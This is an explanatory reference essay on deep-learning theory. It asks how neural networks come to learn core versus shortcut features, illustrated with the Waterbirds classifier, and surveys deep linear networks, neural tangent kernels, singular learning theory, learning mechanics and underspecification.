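# What neural networks learn: the theory of learned representations and why some learned features fail

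## What is a learned representation, and why does a theory of it matter?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object, through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. These steps use adjustable numbers called weights, often millions or billions of them, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Between input and output, the network computes intermediate numbers, and the pattern of those numbers is its *representation* of the input. Training produces these representations without anyone deciding in advance what they will describe, whereas engineers designed the intermediate descriptions in older pattern-recognition systems by hand.

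Learning representations from data works remarkably well, but there is no general theory of which properties of its inputs a network will represent, or of when those properties will stop indicating the right answer. Some researchers argue that this gap now limits both the design of learning methods and the safe use of the resulting networks.

### A classifier of birds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study what happens when the background of a photograph predicts the correct label. The task is to classify birds as waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) or landbirds (all others). They cut each bird out of an existing photograph and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Of the 4,795 training images, 95% show a bird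 on its usual background. The rarest combination, a waterbird on land, occurs 56 times. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Researchers still test new methods on the dataset. For example, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on it and on a version with corrected labels.

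A photograph enters the network as a list of numbers *x*, the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel. The first layer computes many weighted sums of these numbers, adds a constant to each, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function σ, often one that replaces negative values with zero:

h₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁)

The next layer does the same to h₁, giving h₂ = σ(W₂h₁ + b₂), and so on. The entries of these vectors are called *activations*, and all the activations at a given layer together form that layer's representation of the photograph. Later layers work only from this representation, and the last layer turns it into two scores, one for "waterbird" and one for "landbird". Without the nonlinear function σ, the whole stack would reduce to a single weighted sum. *Deep Learning for AI* traces the design to the observation that human intelligence arises from networks of simple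 neurons that learn by changing the strengths of their connections.

At the start the weights are usually random and the scores meaningless. Training needs a measure of error, the loss L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights and constants together. The loss is large when the network gives the correct label a low score. Gradient descent then repeats one update:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

The gradient ∇L measures, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The update moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction, and η sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the method is called *stochastic* gradient descent, or SGD. People choose the photographs, the labels, the arrangement of layers, the loss and the step size, but they don't choose the features. Nothing in the update refers to a bill or a wave,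 so training keeps a change that lowers the loss whether it makes an early activation respond to webbed feet or to rippled water.

In networks trained on photographs, the first layer typically responds to edges at particular places and angles, the second to small arrangements of edges, and later layers to combinations that match parts of familiar objects. This is a coarse, after-the-fact description, and it does not settle whether the later layers will respond to parts of the bird or parts of the lake in a photograph.

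### Core features and shortcuts

A *feature* here is a property of the input that the network encodes and can use. Bill shape may be one, and a blue expanse at the bottom of the image may be another. Bill shape is a *core feature* because its link with the right answer holds in any setting where the task is posed, since a gull on a forest floor is still a waterbird. The blue expanse is a *shortcut*, a feature whose link with the right answer holds in the training data but not in the task itself. Other names for the pair are also in use, and *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) calls the bird the invariant feature and the background the spurious one.

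Suppose a network used only the background. It would classify 95% of the training images correctly, and 95% of any new images mixed in the same proportions. The second figure is its *in-distribution accuracy*. On the balanced test images, the same network would score 50%, the same as chance. The change in the mix is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a network is trained on and the data it is used on, and accuracy on the shifted data is *out-of-distribution accuracy*. The network would also get every waterbird on land wrong, so its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, would be zero. Real networks use mixtures of features and fall somewhere between this extreme and the ideal.

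Shortcuts are one kind of *brittle feature*, a feature that predicts the right answer on the training data but fails under a distribution shift or a small perturbation. Some brittle features are not shortcuts. For example, a faint pattern in plumage might distinguish the two kinds of bird in every country and season, yet disappear when someone compresses the image.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts by sorting decision rules into nested sets. Only some of all possible rules fit the training data, only some of those also succeed on fresh data of the same kind, and only some of those keep working when the data change in ways that leave the task alone. Shortcut rules succeed on the fresh data but fail when the data change. Geirhos and colleagues add that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder".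 If the same network has to sort the same photographs by habitat, the water becomes the core feature and the bird becomes the shortcut. A theory that tells good features from bad ones therefore needs some account of the task, and the training data may not contain it.

Two common practices bring in features from outside the training set. The first is *transfer learning*, reusing a network trained on one task or dataset for another, often with further training (fine-tuning). Sagawa and colleagues, for example, built the bird classifier from ResNet50, a standard image network, with weights from earlier training. Some of the features it used were therefore present before it was trained on the bird images. Transfer learning can greatly reduce the data needed for the new task, but it can also leave the network worse at that task than training from scratch would, which researchers call *negative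 transfer*.

An *auxiliary task* is an extra training objective meant to improve performance on the main one. The original bird photographs came with species labels and an outline of each bird, so one could add a second error term to the loss and train the network to trace the outline as well as name the kind of bird. Activations that encode where the bird is might also help the network tell what kind it is. Before paying for outlines, it would be useful to know whether they would help and whether the network would then stop using the lake.

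### What a theory could do

A theory might define what a feature is. Saying that the bird classifier "has learned the background" could mean that a single activation rises whenever there is water in the picture, or that a weighted combination of activations does. It could also mean that a second, small model can predict the background from the activations, or that swapping the background changes the classifier's answer. These meanings are not equivalent, because a network may carry good information about the background in its middle layers and ignore it at the last one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) still lists the formal definition of features as an open problem.

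Another task for a theory is to predict which features training produces. The architecture, images, loss and update rule are all known before training starts. Ideally, we could use them to derive whether the network will encode bills, backgrounds or both, and how strongly its answers will depend on each. We could then predict how much less the network would rely on the background if 80% of the birds stood on their usual background instead of 95%, and whether 500 waterbirds on land would be enough to prevent that reliance when 56 are not. At present, researchers find out by training the network and examining the result.

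A theory of learned representations should also let us predict how far a trained network's accuracy will drop, and on which cases, given a description of where it will operate. This is easy for Waterbirds, because its designers deliberately correlated the type of bird with the background and recorded the background of every image. An archive of hospital scans has no such record, so nobody knows which of its many regularities could mislead a network as the backgrounds do in Waterbirds.

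A theory that succeeds at one of these jobs may still fail at another. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that one can predict a property by fitting a curve to past training runs without understanding what drives it. Developers already use scaling laws this way to forecast a large model's loss from the losses of smaller ones. And even with a perfect account of which features training produces, one could not tell which will fail without facts about the world in which the network will be used.

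### The claim and its proponents

The rest of this reference examines a two-part claim about the lack of a theory of learned representations. The first part is that it makes better learning algorithms harder to design, because people must search for them by trial and error. The second is that it makes brittle features harder to detect before they fail, which matters most where failure has serious consequences. One part could be true without the other. For example, a field might be very good at inventing algorithms by trial and error and still be repeatedly surprised by what those algorithms had learned.

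Both parts appear in a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that works on the risks of advanced AI. On design, AISI's *Learning Theory* observes that developers control only a few settings, such as the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the batch size, the architecture and the order of the data, and that no concise theory predicts how these settings shape the final network. The agenda lists standard tools whose success still has no settled explanation, including momentum, batch normalisation and the choice of batch size. AISI argues that without a theory, developers rely on trial and error and hope.

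The agenda's discussion of failure starts from the fact that a training set fixes behaviour only on the inputs it contains. Infinitely many functions agree on those inputs and differ elsewhere. Which of them a network learns depends on its *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes a learning method favour one function over others that fit the training data equally well. Yet AISI complains that when a language model fails out of distribution, most explanations amount to "post-hoc stories" that the model relied on a brittle shortcut. A quantitative theory could have predicted the failure. One of the agenda's examples is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction (A is B) often cannot supply it in the other (B is A).

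The complaint seems fair. Saying after the test that the bird classifier relied on the background only restates the test result, and it gives no figure for the next dataset. But a research agenda is meant to attract research to gaps, and this one gives no count of explanations to support its "most". It shows that a prediction is lacking, but not that a theory is the only way to get one.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain in which patterns in the training data shape a model's internal structure, and that structure determines how the model behaves on new inputs. Two networks can perform equally well in training while computing their answers in different ways, so ordinary testing cannot fully establish how they will behave outside training. The paper focuses mainly on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people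 want, because current alignment methods mostly adjust the training data and so change the structure only indirectly.

To show how this can go wrong they turn to singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical framework for models in which many different settings of the weights give the same behaviour. The result they use concerns Bayesian inference, which spreads probability over all settings of the weights in the light of *n* examples. Applied to the birds, it runs as follows. Let one region of settings implement the background rule, which is simple and somewhat inaccurate, and another the bird rule, which is complex and accurate. Write *a* for the amount by which the bird rule has the lower average loss per image, and *c* for the amount by which it has the higher complexity. (Complexity here is the "local learning coefficient", which is low when a broad range of nearby settings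 does almost as well.) Leaving out smaller terms,

log-odds of the background rule over the bird rule ≈ c·log n − a·n

When *n* is small, the complexity term can outweigh the accuracy term, making the simpler, less accurate rule more probable. As *n* grows, the accuracy term must eventually become larger. With invented values of a = 0.1 and c = 50, the switch comes at roughly 4,200 images. So even if the right rule has the lowest loss on a dataset, the wrong rule may still be more probable when the learner has too few examples.

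Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present this existence argument as a proof of concept. SGD is not Bayesian inference, and their evidence that the two behave alike comes from an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on small transformers (the kind of network behind language models). In that experiment, training first approached a simpler solution and then moved to a more complex one. But the simpler solution generalised, while the complex one had memorised its training tasks. A preference for simplicity can evidently help the user as well as harm them, depending on what is simple in the data.

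Biderman and colleagues reach a similar position from the practical side. They argue that researchers study and patch finished models when they should ask why a behaviour arose in training. They list three abilities, from easiest to hardest: predicting what a training run will produce, intervening during the run, and designing a procedure that reliably produces the wanted result. The third ability is the first half of the claim, stated as a goal.

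### The case for doing without

Many competent people think that more data, larger models and thorough testing are enough without a theory of representations. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning reached its present capabilities with essentially no theory of how internal structure relates to generalisation. The bird example also supports the sceptics, because you can find the fault by sorting the test images by background and counting errors. A natural remedy is to collect more photographs of ducks on lawns, and a broad enough collection will contain them anyway. A more pessimistic argument for the same policy is that networks are too complex for useful theory, so effort should go into safeguards around them.

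Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that scale alone would not remove shortcuts, because large datasets have systematic biases of their own. That claim predates today's largest models and needs to be checked against them. Biderman and colleagues argue that engineering fixes do not carry over reliably to new cases, and that success at one scale gives limited guidance at the next. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw a comparison with steam engines, which were first developed by tinkering. When engineers pushed them to higher pressures and temperatures, people died, and making the engines safe came to require thermodynamics. But the comparison also supports building before there is a theory, since steam engines were useful for about a century before thermodynamics, which was developed largely because there were engines to study.

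Testing works when the test can include the shift that matters and the errors made in the meantime are tolerable. To build such a test, someone must identify the suspect attribute and gather examples that break its link with the answer. These conditions are easy to meet for birds and backgrounds. They were harder to meet for the pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues describe, because someone had to suspect that it had learned to recognise the hospital a scan came from before they could test for it.

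## What can theory now predict about the features a network learns?

Researchers can calculate which features several simplified kinds of network will learn from a given dataset and training procedure. Nobody can yet do this for an ordinary network trained on, say, a collection of hospital scans, but researchers have found a few regularities in the features that ordinary networks learn. Each simplification removes a property that ordinary networks have, so the value of a result depends on how well it holds when the missing property is restored.

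### Deep linear networks

A *deep linear network* is a network without the nonlinear function σ. With two layers of weights, it computes f(x) = W₂W₁x. One layer could compute the same function, but two layers learn it differently because gradient descent changes both factors of the product W₂W₁ at once. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations for the whole course of training.

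Saxe and colleagues assumed a squared-error loss, very small steps, and inputs that are uncorrelated with one another and equally variable. Under these assumptions, the network can learn only the correlations between inputs and outputs. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits these correlations into separate patterns, each of which links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs with a strength s. In data on living things, a strong pattern might link the signs of being an animal to moving and breathing, and a weaker one might link the signs of being a bird to wings and feathers. They also chose starting weights that keep the patterns from interfering with one another.

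For one pattern, let p be the weight leading into the hidden layer and q the weight leading out of it, so that a = pq measures how far the network has learned the pattern. The gradient for p is proportional to q, and the gradient for q is proportional to p. If the two weights start equal they stay equal, and a obeys

da/dt = (2/τ)·a·(s − a)

where τ is the inverse of the step size. From a starting value a₀, the solution is

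a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ))

Learning starts slowly, because each weight's gradient contains the other weight and both are small. It then speeds up, and levels off at s.

Suppose one pattern has strength 3 and another has strength 1, and both start at a₀ = 0.001. The stronger pattern reaches half its final strength at about 1.33τ, when the weaker is at about 1.4% of its own. The weaker pattern reaches half at about 3.45τ. If training stopped at 2τ, the network would have learned the stronger pattern to 98% of its final strength and the weaker to 5%. This difference in timing comes from depth, since a single layer under the same assumptions, starting from zero, would reach the halfway point of both patterns at 0.69τ.

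So for these networks we can predict from the data alone which features will appear, in what order and when. We can also predict which will never appear, because a network with fewer hidden units than there are patterns in the data learns only the strongest patterns.

Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations that used 32 items, each with 1,000 properties generated from a branching tree, so that items on nearby branches shared more properties. The formula roughly matched the learning curves of linear networks that started from small random weights, and of a network with a nonlinear hidden layer, though they warned that the second match probably depends on the problem. *Neural networks* (2023), a review chapter, adds that later work on deep linear networks reproduced several findings about how children acquire concepts, including that they learn broad distinctions before finer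 ones.

In general, training favors solutions that use few patterns, which *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) calls a low-rank inductive bias. According to Simon and colleagues, smaller starting weights, greater depth and noisier batches all strengthen this bias, and nonlinear networks also tend to learn simpler functions first. But the formula does not apply to the bird classifier. Bird and background are strongly correlated in Waterbirds, which violates the formula's assumption about inputs. A network with one output, waterbird or landbird, also has only one pattern to learn, and bill and lake both contribute to it, so the theory gives no separate learning curves for them.

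### Lazy and rich training

Another way to simplify a network is to keep σ but treat the output as a linear function of the weights, near their random starting values θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) is a long list of numbers, one for each weight. It depends on the photograph but does not change during training, so it acts as a fixed set of features, and training only decides how much each one counts. The *neural tangent kernel* compares these lists for two inputs:

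K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

K(x, x′) measures how far a training step on x moves the network's output for x′. If K is large for two photographs, training the network on the label of one moves its output for the other in the same direction.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this approximation becomes exact for a standard network as its layers grow infinitely wide. In that limit the kernel stays constant throughout training. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains that this turns a hard optimisation problem into a convex one, which has no false minima, and that the error of a very wide network on new data approaches that of kernel regression, a well-understood statistical method. Simon and colleagues report that researchers can then predict the average test error for any target function from the architecture and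 the structure of the inputs. Jacot and colleagues also showed that the network learns fastest along the kernel's largest principal components, which depend on the architecture and the inputs but not on the labels.

This picture does not include feature learning. Researchers disagree about how to define the term, but Simon and colleagues note that all agree a network's hidden activations for a given example must at least change from their initial values. These activations do not change in the infinitely wide limit described by the kernel.

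Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that a network's internal activations can stay almost fixed during training because of the scale of its output, not its width. If the output is multiplied by α = 100, the weights need to move only one hundredth as far to produce the same change in the output, so the network can fit its labels while its activations barely change. They called this *lazy training*. If the output starts at zero, the distance the weights travel over a given training time shrinks in proportion to 1/α. With a small multiplier, the weights must move a long way to fit the labels, and the activations change with them. Researchers call this the *rich* regime.

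Chizat and colleagues trained a small "student" network to imitate a "teacher" network with three hidden neurons. The student's neurons turned towards the teacher's three directions when its weights started small. With large starting weights, its neurons hardly moved, and it did worse on new data despite fitting the training data almost as well.

They then trained VGG-11, a standard image network, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset at increasing values of α, from 1 to ten million. As α rose, accuracy fell and then levelled off. In a further comparison, a widened VGG-11 scored 89.7% on test images after ordinary training and 61.7% after lazy training. A widened ResNet scored 91.0% and 56.7%.

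These gaps overstate the value of learned features. The lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on their own training images, which Chizat and colleagues traced to a badly conditioned problem, in which some directions are learned far more slowly than others. They also cite a lazy network with a purpose-built architecture that reached 77.4%, and a linear classifier on fixed random features that reached 84.2%. The classifier learned no features, yet it came within seven points of the best network. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that the kernel explains why ordinary image networks work so well.

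Very wide networks can learn features too. Simon and colleagues describe how dividing the output by the width, instead of by its square root, keeps the hidden activations changing during training even in the infinite-width limit. The same architecture can therefore learn features or not, depending on a scaling factor that a user might not think about. Simon and colleagues also cite recent evidence that language models stay close to the lazy picture during fine-tuning, so that picture may still have some practical use.

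### Tasks with a few relevant directions

It remains to say which features a rich network learns and how much it gains from them. Theorists have made most headway with artificial tasks in which the answer depends on only a small part of the input. In a *single-index model*, the label is

y = g(w·x)

where w is one hidden direction in the space of inputs and g is some nonlinear function. A *multi-index model* has several such directions, y = g(w₁·x, …, w_k·x), with k much smaller than the number of inputs. The inputs themselves are usually Gaussian noise.

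For such tasks, theorists have proved that networks that learn features need fewer examples than kernel methods do, roughly because they have fewer numbers to estimate. If x has 1,000 coordinates and g squares its argument, a kernel method that treats all directions alike must in effect estimate a coefficient for every product of two coordinates, about half a million in total, while a network that finds w needs only the 1,000 coordinates of w. Simon and colleagues report that the first-layer weights grow in the relevant directions during training, so the network's features come to match the structure of the task.

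How easily the network finds them depends on g. If g(z) = z, each coordinate of x correlates with the label in proportion to its weight in w, so the first gradient steps point toward w. If g(z) = z², those correlations are zero for Gaussian inputs, and the network has to rely on higher-order statistics.

These models come closer than the others to predicting which features a network learns, because they start with a task and derive the features. But the task already contains the answer, since the relevant directions are defined as those that determine the label in the training distribution. Photographs are not Gaussian noise, and nobody can write down the few directions on which "waterbird" depends. If the background predicts the label nearly as well as the bird does, a direction that tracks the background also helps lower the loss, and nothing in these models identifies it as the wrong one.

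### Regularities in trained networks

Other researchers have worked in the opposite direction, measuring ordinary networks and looking for simple laws. One such law concerns the first layer. Simon and colleagues credit it to Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2024), and it goes by the name of the *neural feature ansatz* (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer):

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ E[∇ₓf(x) ∇ₓf(x)ᵀ]

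Here ∇ₓf is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which measures how the output would change if each pixel changed a little, and E is an average over the data. For any direction v in input space, the left side of the equation determines how strongly the first layer amplifies a change along v, and the right side determines how strongly the final output responds to it. Under the ansatz, the squares of these two quantities are proportional.

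Part of the ansatz holds for any network, because the output cannot change along a direction that the first layer maps to zero. Its substantive prediction is that training leaves the first layer with little sensitivity to directions that the later layers don't use. In a single-index model, for example, a well-trained network's output changes only along w, so the ansatz implies that the first layer amplifies only w.

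Simon and colleagues call the rule heuristic and inexact, but they say it often predicts the directions the first layer amplifies most with striking accuracy. Similar rules hold deeper in the network, and so far there are only partial explanations for them. The main limitation is that f, on the right side, is the trained network, so the equation relates two properties of a network that has already been trained. It could show that a bird classifier's first layer has adapted to lakes, but only after training, when swapping the image backgrounds could also show this.

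*Neural collapse*, which Simon and colleagues credit to Papyan and colleagues (2020), occurs at the other end of the network. By the end of training a classifier with C classes, the last hidden layer's activations for each class's training examples cluster tightly around their average. The C averages form a regular simplex, in which every pair is equally far apart: two opposite points for two classes, an equilateral triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four. Later theory explained this arrangement as the one that minimises the usual classification loss plus a small penalty on large weights. The classes also separate gradually through the earlier layers.

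Neural collapse is an accurate prediction about a representation, and it requires almost no information about the data. For the same reason, it can't be used to predict whether a network relies on brittle features. A fully collapsed bird classifier would map its training images to two points, one for each class. It could do this by recognising birds, or by recognising backgrounds and memorising the 5% of images where the background misleads, and the two points would look the same in either case.

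### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, the source of the earlier trade-off between the accurate bird rule and the simple background rule, assigns each region of weight settings a free energy,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where n is the number of examples, L is the lowest average loss in the region, and λ is the learning coefficient. Regions with low free energy receive most of the probability.

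The learning coefficient λ describes how the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the region's minimum shrinks as ε gets smaller. The volume shrinks like ε^λ. For two weights with loss w₁² + w₂², these settings form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁², it is flat along w₂, and the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only 10. Flat directions like this are common in neural networks. For example, if a neuron outputs zero for every input, changing its outgoing weights has no effect on the loss.

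*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk from 2025, uses this to explain why large networks generalise. Older Bayesian theory penalises a model for every parameter, so a network with a billion of them should overfit badly. If most directions are flat, the actual penalty is much smaller. Singular learning theory also predicts that the switch from a simple rule to a more accurate one, described earlier, happens suddenly.

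Proponents of this theory and of the others disagree mainly about method. Simon and colleagues describe it as sharing their goal but using different tools. Because stochastic gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, the talk proposes deriving predictions for an idealised Bayesian learner and then testing them on real networks. This is reasonable, but each prediction about a real network remains a conjecture until someone tests it. A further difficulty for anyone interested in features is that the learning coefficient measures how complex a solution is but not what it computes. Someone must identify the region of weights that implements the background rule before the formula can compare it with the bird rule.

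### The case for a "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a single science, which they call *learning mechanics* by analogy with the branches of physics. It would describe how a network's weights and representations change during training, mostly through averages over many weights and examples, and would be judged by its quantitative predictions. They cite five kinds of evidence: solvable special cases, informative limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, a growing understanding of training settings, and behaviour that recurs across very different networks, including a reported convergence of their representations.

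Their best argument is that nothing about training is hidden. Physicists had to infer the laws of motion from observations, whereas the update rule of a neural network is known exactly, and anyone can record every weight and activation. The obstacle is complexity, but complex systems sometimes follow simple laws. One example is the *sharpness* of the loss, which is its curvature in the steepest-curving direction. When researchers train ordinary networks with gradient descent on the full dataset, the sharpness typically climbs to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hovers there. The threshold is 2/η because, in a valley with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηh, so the steps overshoot by more and more once h exceeds 2/η. Later work explained that training doesn't then diverge because the growing oscillations drive the weights towards flatter regions.

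This is impressive science, but it concerns the weights. Simon and colleagues list the lack of a definition of a feature as one of ten open directions. Researchers who take trained networks apart usually assume that features correspond to directions in the space of activations, that they sit in particular places, and that few are active at once. A theory would have to say when these assumptions hold. Simon and colleagues expect that learning mechanics alone will be too low-level for questions of meaning. They point out that nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels, which is why people use neural networks to do it. Nobody can write down such a formula for bills or lakes either.

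They also admit that there is no theory of natural data. Some regularities are well established, such as the power laws for word frequencies in text and spatial detail in images, but nobody knows which statistics of a dataset determine what a network learns from it. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic response from a researcher in the field, reports finding no satisfying theory of data and names single-index models as the closest thing to one. Those models assume that data have a few relevant directions, but they give no method for predicting what the directions are in a set of hospital scans.

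Theory also lacks a general measure of simplicity. Almost every result above involves some preference for simple functions, but simplicity means something different each time. In a deep linear network it means using few patterns, in a lazy network it means lying along the kernel's largest components, and in singular learning theory it means a low learning coefficient. Simon and colleagues ask whether a general measure underlies such cases, and say that researchers have so far made the preference precise only in very specific settings. Without a general measure, it is easy to say after training that a network learned the simpler feature, but hard to use simplicity to predict which feature it will learn.

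The solvable models each leave out something important. Deep linear networks have realistic, nonlinear training dynamics but can represent only linear functions, while kernel methods represent nonlinear functions but learn no features. Simon and colleagues know of special cases that combine both kinds of nonlinearity, but no general model. Much of the work also rests on what they call the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that a real network roughly approximates an infinitely large one. They have not proved it, but they say it would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could supply.

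### Is such a theory hopeless, or unnecessary?

Many researchers are pessimistic about finding a theory of deep learning, and Simon and colleagues answer several of their objections. One objection is that able people have looked for such a theory for decades without success. They reply that the successes worth explaining are recent, that experiments are now cheap and informative, that the field has drawn in physicists and neuroscientists, and that other sciences also took decades. These replies show that past failure isn't conclusive, but they are weaker as reasons to expect success. Simon and colleagues say the two main solvable models are still deep linear networks and kernel methods, and Saxe and colleagues published their solution for deep linear networks in 2013. *Quick Paper Review*, a critical response to Simon and colleagues' paper, complains that learning mechanics has mostly accounted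 for phenomena that people already knew about.

Another objection is that language models are far too complex for a theory built on such primitive objects. Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory of them is a long way off, but answer that "local" theories of particular parts are already useful. Their examples include scaling laws, rules for adjusting training settings as models grow, and theoretically motivated optimisers. Scaling laws are a weaker example than the rules for adjusting settings. Simon and colleagues themselves say that no theory can reliably predict the exponents of scaling laws in advance, whereas theorists derived the rules by studying infinitely wide networks. *Quick Paper Review* accepts these rules as the notable exception to theory's poor practical record, but argues that experiments or a toy model could have revealed them. It also says, based on conversations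 with engineers, that academic theory of this kind has not helped with language models in practice, though this is hearsay.

All these examples bear on how to train a network efficiently, and they do not help detect brittle features. *Quick Paper Review* also notes that learning mechanics does not try to recover the algorithm that any particular network has learned, so it could not be used to audit one. Simon and colleagues would leave that job to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, and hope to give it firmer foundations. That division of labour is plausible, but it means that even a successful learning mechanics might not, on its own, reveal that a given classifier relies on the lake.

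Some critics say that the field needs a theory of data instead of a theory of learning. In the discussion below *Quick Paper Review*, one commenter argues that sophisticated theories of learning have explained so little about the best language models that the missing complexity must lie in the data. The reviewer answers that the learner matters too, since a rock can't generalise however much data it is given. Simon and colleagues think that both theories are necessary, and the bird example supports this. A theory of data could describe how strongly gulls are linked with water in the photographs, but a theory of learning is needed to explain how far a network comes to depend on that link.

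The last objection is that AI systems will soon do this research themselves. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that people will probably work alongside AI systems for some time before any breakthrough, and that people who want to oversee such systems will need a theory they can understand. *Quick Paper Review* finds this the weakest of their answers, largely because its author doubts that present theory is useful. The period of working alongside AI systems is also only a forecast, and it could prove wrong if automated research progresses quickly. The point about oversight is sounder, because it doesn't depend on who does the research. If an AI system produced a theory of what networks learn, people would still need to understand and test the theory before using it to judge a medical classifier or the AI system that produced it.

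## Does good performance fix what a network has learned?

Researchers cannot yet predict from theory which features an ordinary network will learn, but they might not need to if networks with equally good test scores always learned the same features. They could then examine one bird classifier with 97% accuracy thoroughly and trust other bird classifiers with the same score. If classifiers with equal scores can learn different features, researchers have to examine each new one separately.

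Two networks can be alike in their scores, in their answers to each input, or in how they encode the inputs. Equal scores don't imply identical answers, since two classifiers that each get 3% of images wrong may get different images wrong. Much of the apparent disagreement in this field comes from researchers measuring different kinds of similarity.

### Retraining the same model

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data like the training data. One of its examples is forecasting an epidemic with a standard model, in which infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow in proportion to e^((β −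 1/D)t), so early data determine only the difference β − 1/D. With invented values, β = 1.3 and D = 1 give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so do β = 0.35 and D = 20. Both pairs fit the early data, but the first implies that about 3% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second about 58%. Gradient descent can return either pair, depending on where it starts.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images they averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary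 images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. The researchers also tested the copies on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in varied settings. On average, two copies gave different answers for 51% of these photographs, compared with 25% of ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a larger network that had already been trained on a much larger image collection. They fine-tuned it 30 times. Across these runs, its accuracy on ordinary images averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points, but on low-contrast images the standard deviation was 1.9 points.

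D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in language and medicine. They trained BERT, an early language model, from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers also measured how closely each model's gender associations for occupations followed the actual share of women in them. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and the models that relied more on gender were hardly more accurate. In another experiment, they trained networks to predict kidney injury from hospital records, then shifted the recorded times of day and removed unrelated blood tests. After these changes, two networks that differed only in their random seed each reversed many decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times.

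These experiments show that models with similar scores on an ordinary test can behave differently when the data change. But the random seed accounts for only a small part of the loss in accuracy. The 50 image classifiers lost an average of 56 points on pixelated images and differed from one another by only a few points. Networks trained in the same way may share most of their weaknesses, even if they make different individual errors. Some of the medical evidence is weak. Across ten skin-condition classifiers, only one skin type showed more variation in accuracy than chance would easily explain, and D'Amour and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

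### When equal outputs imply equal representations

There are conditions under which two networks must have learned equivalent representations. *Identifiability theory* studies what we can infer about a model's internals from the probabilities it assigns. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, set out a theorem of this kind from earlier work. It covers models that turn an input x into M numbers f(x), the last-layer representation, and compare them with a learned vector g(y) for each possible label y:

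p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

The sum runs over all labels y′. Many classifiers have this form, and so do language models, whose labels are the possible next pieces of text.

Now suppose that a second model, with f′ and g′, assigns exactly the same probability to every label for every input. Choose one label y₀ as a reference. The logarithm of p(y|x)/p(y₀|x) is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), so for every label

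f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

If M of the vectors g(y) − g(y₀) point in independent directions, we have M linear equations for the M numbers in f(x). Solving them gives

f(x) = A f′(x)

where A is a matrix that does not depend on the input. The theorem also requires the first model's representations to vary in all M directions, which makes A invertible. Any property that a weighted sum of activations can recover from one model is then recoverable in the same way from the other.

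The condition on directions requires more labels than numbers in the representation. A language model such as GPT-2 easily meets this requirement, with about 50,000 labels and a representation of a few thousand numbers at most. The bird classifier has two labels, so the theorem would apply to it only if its last-layer representation were a single number. The theorem also does not cover earlier layers, for which Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability as an open problem.

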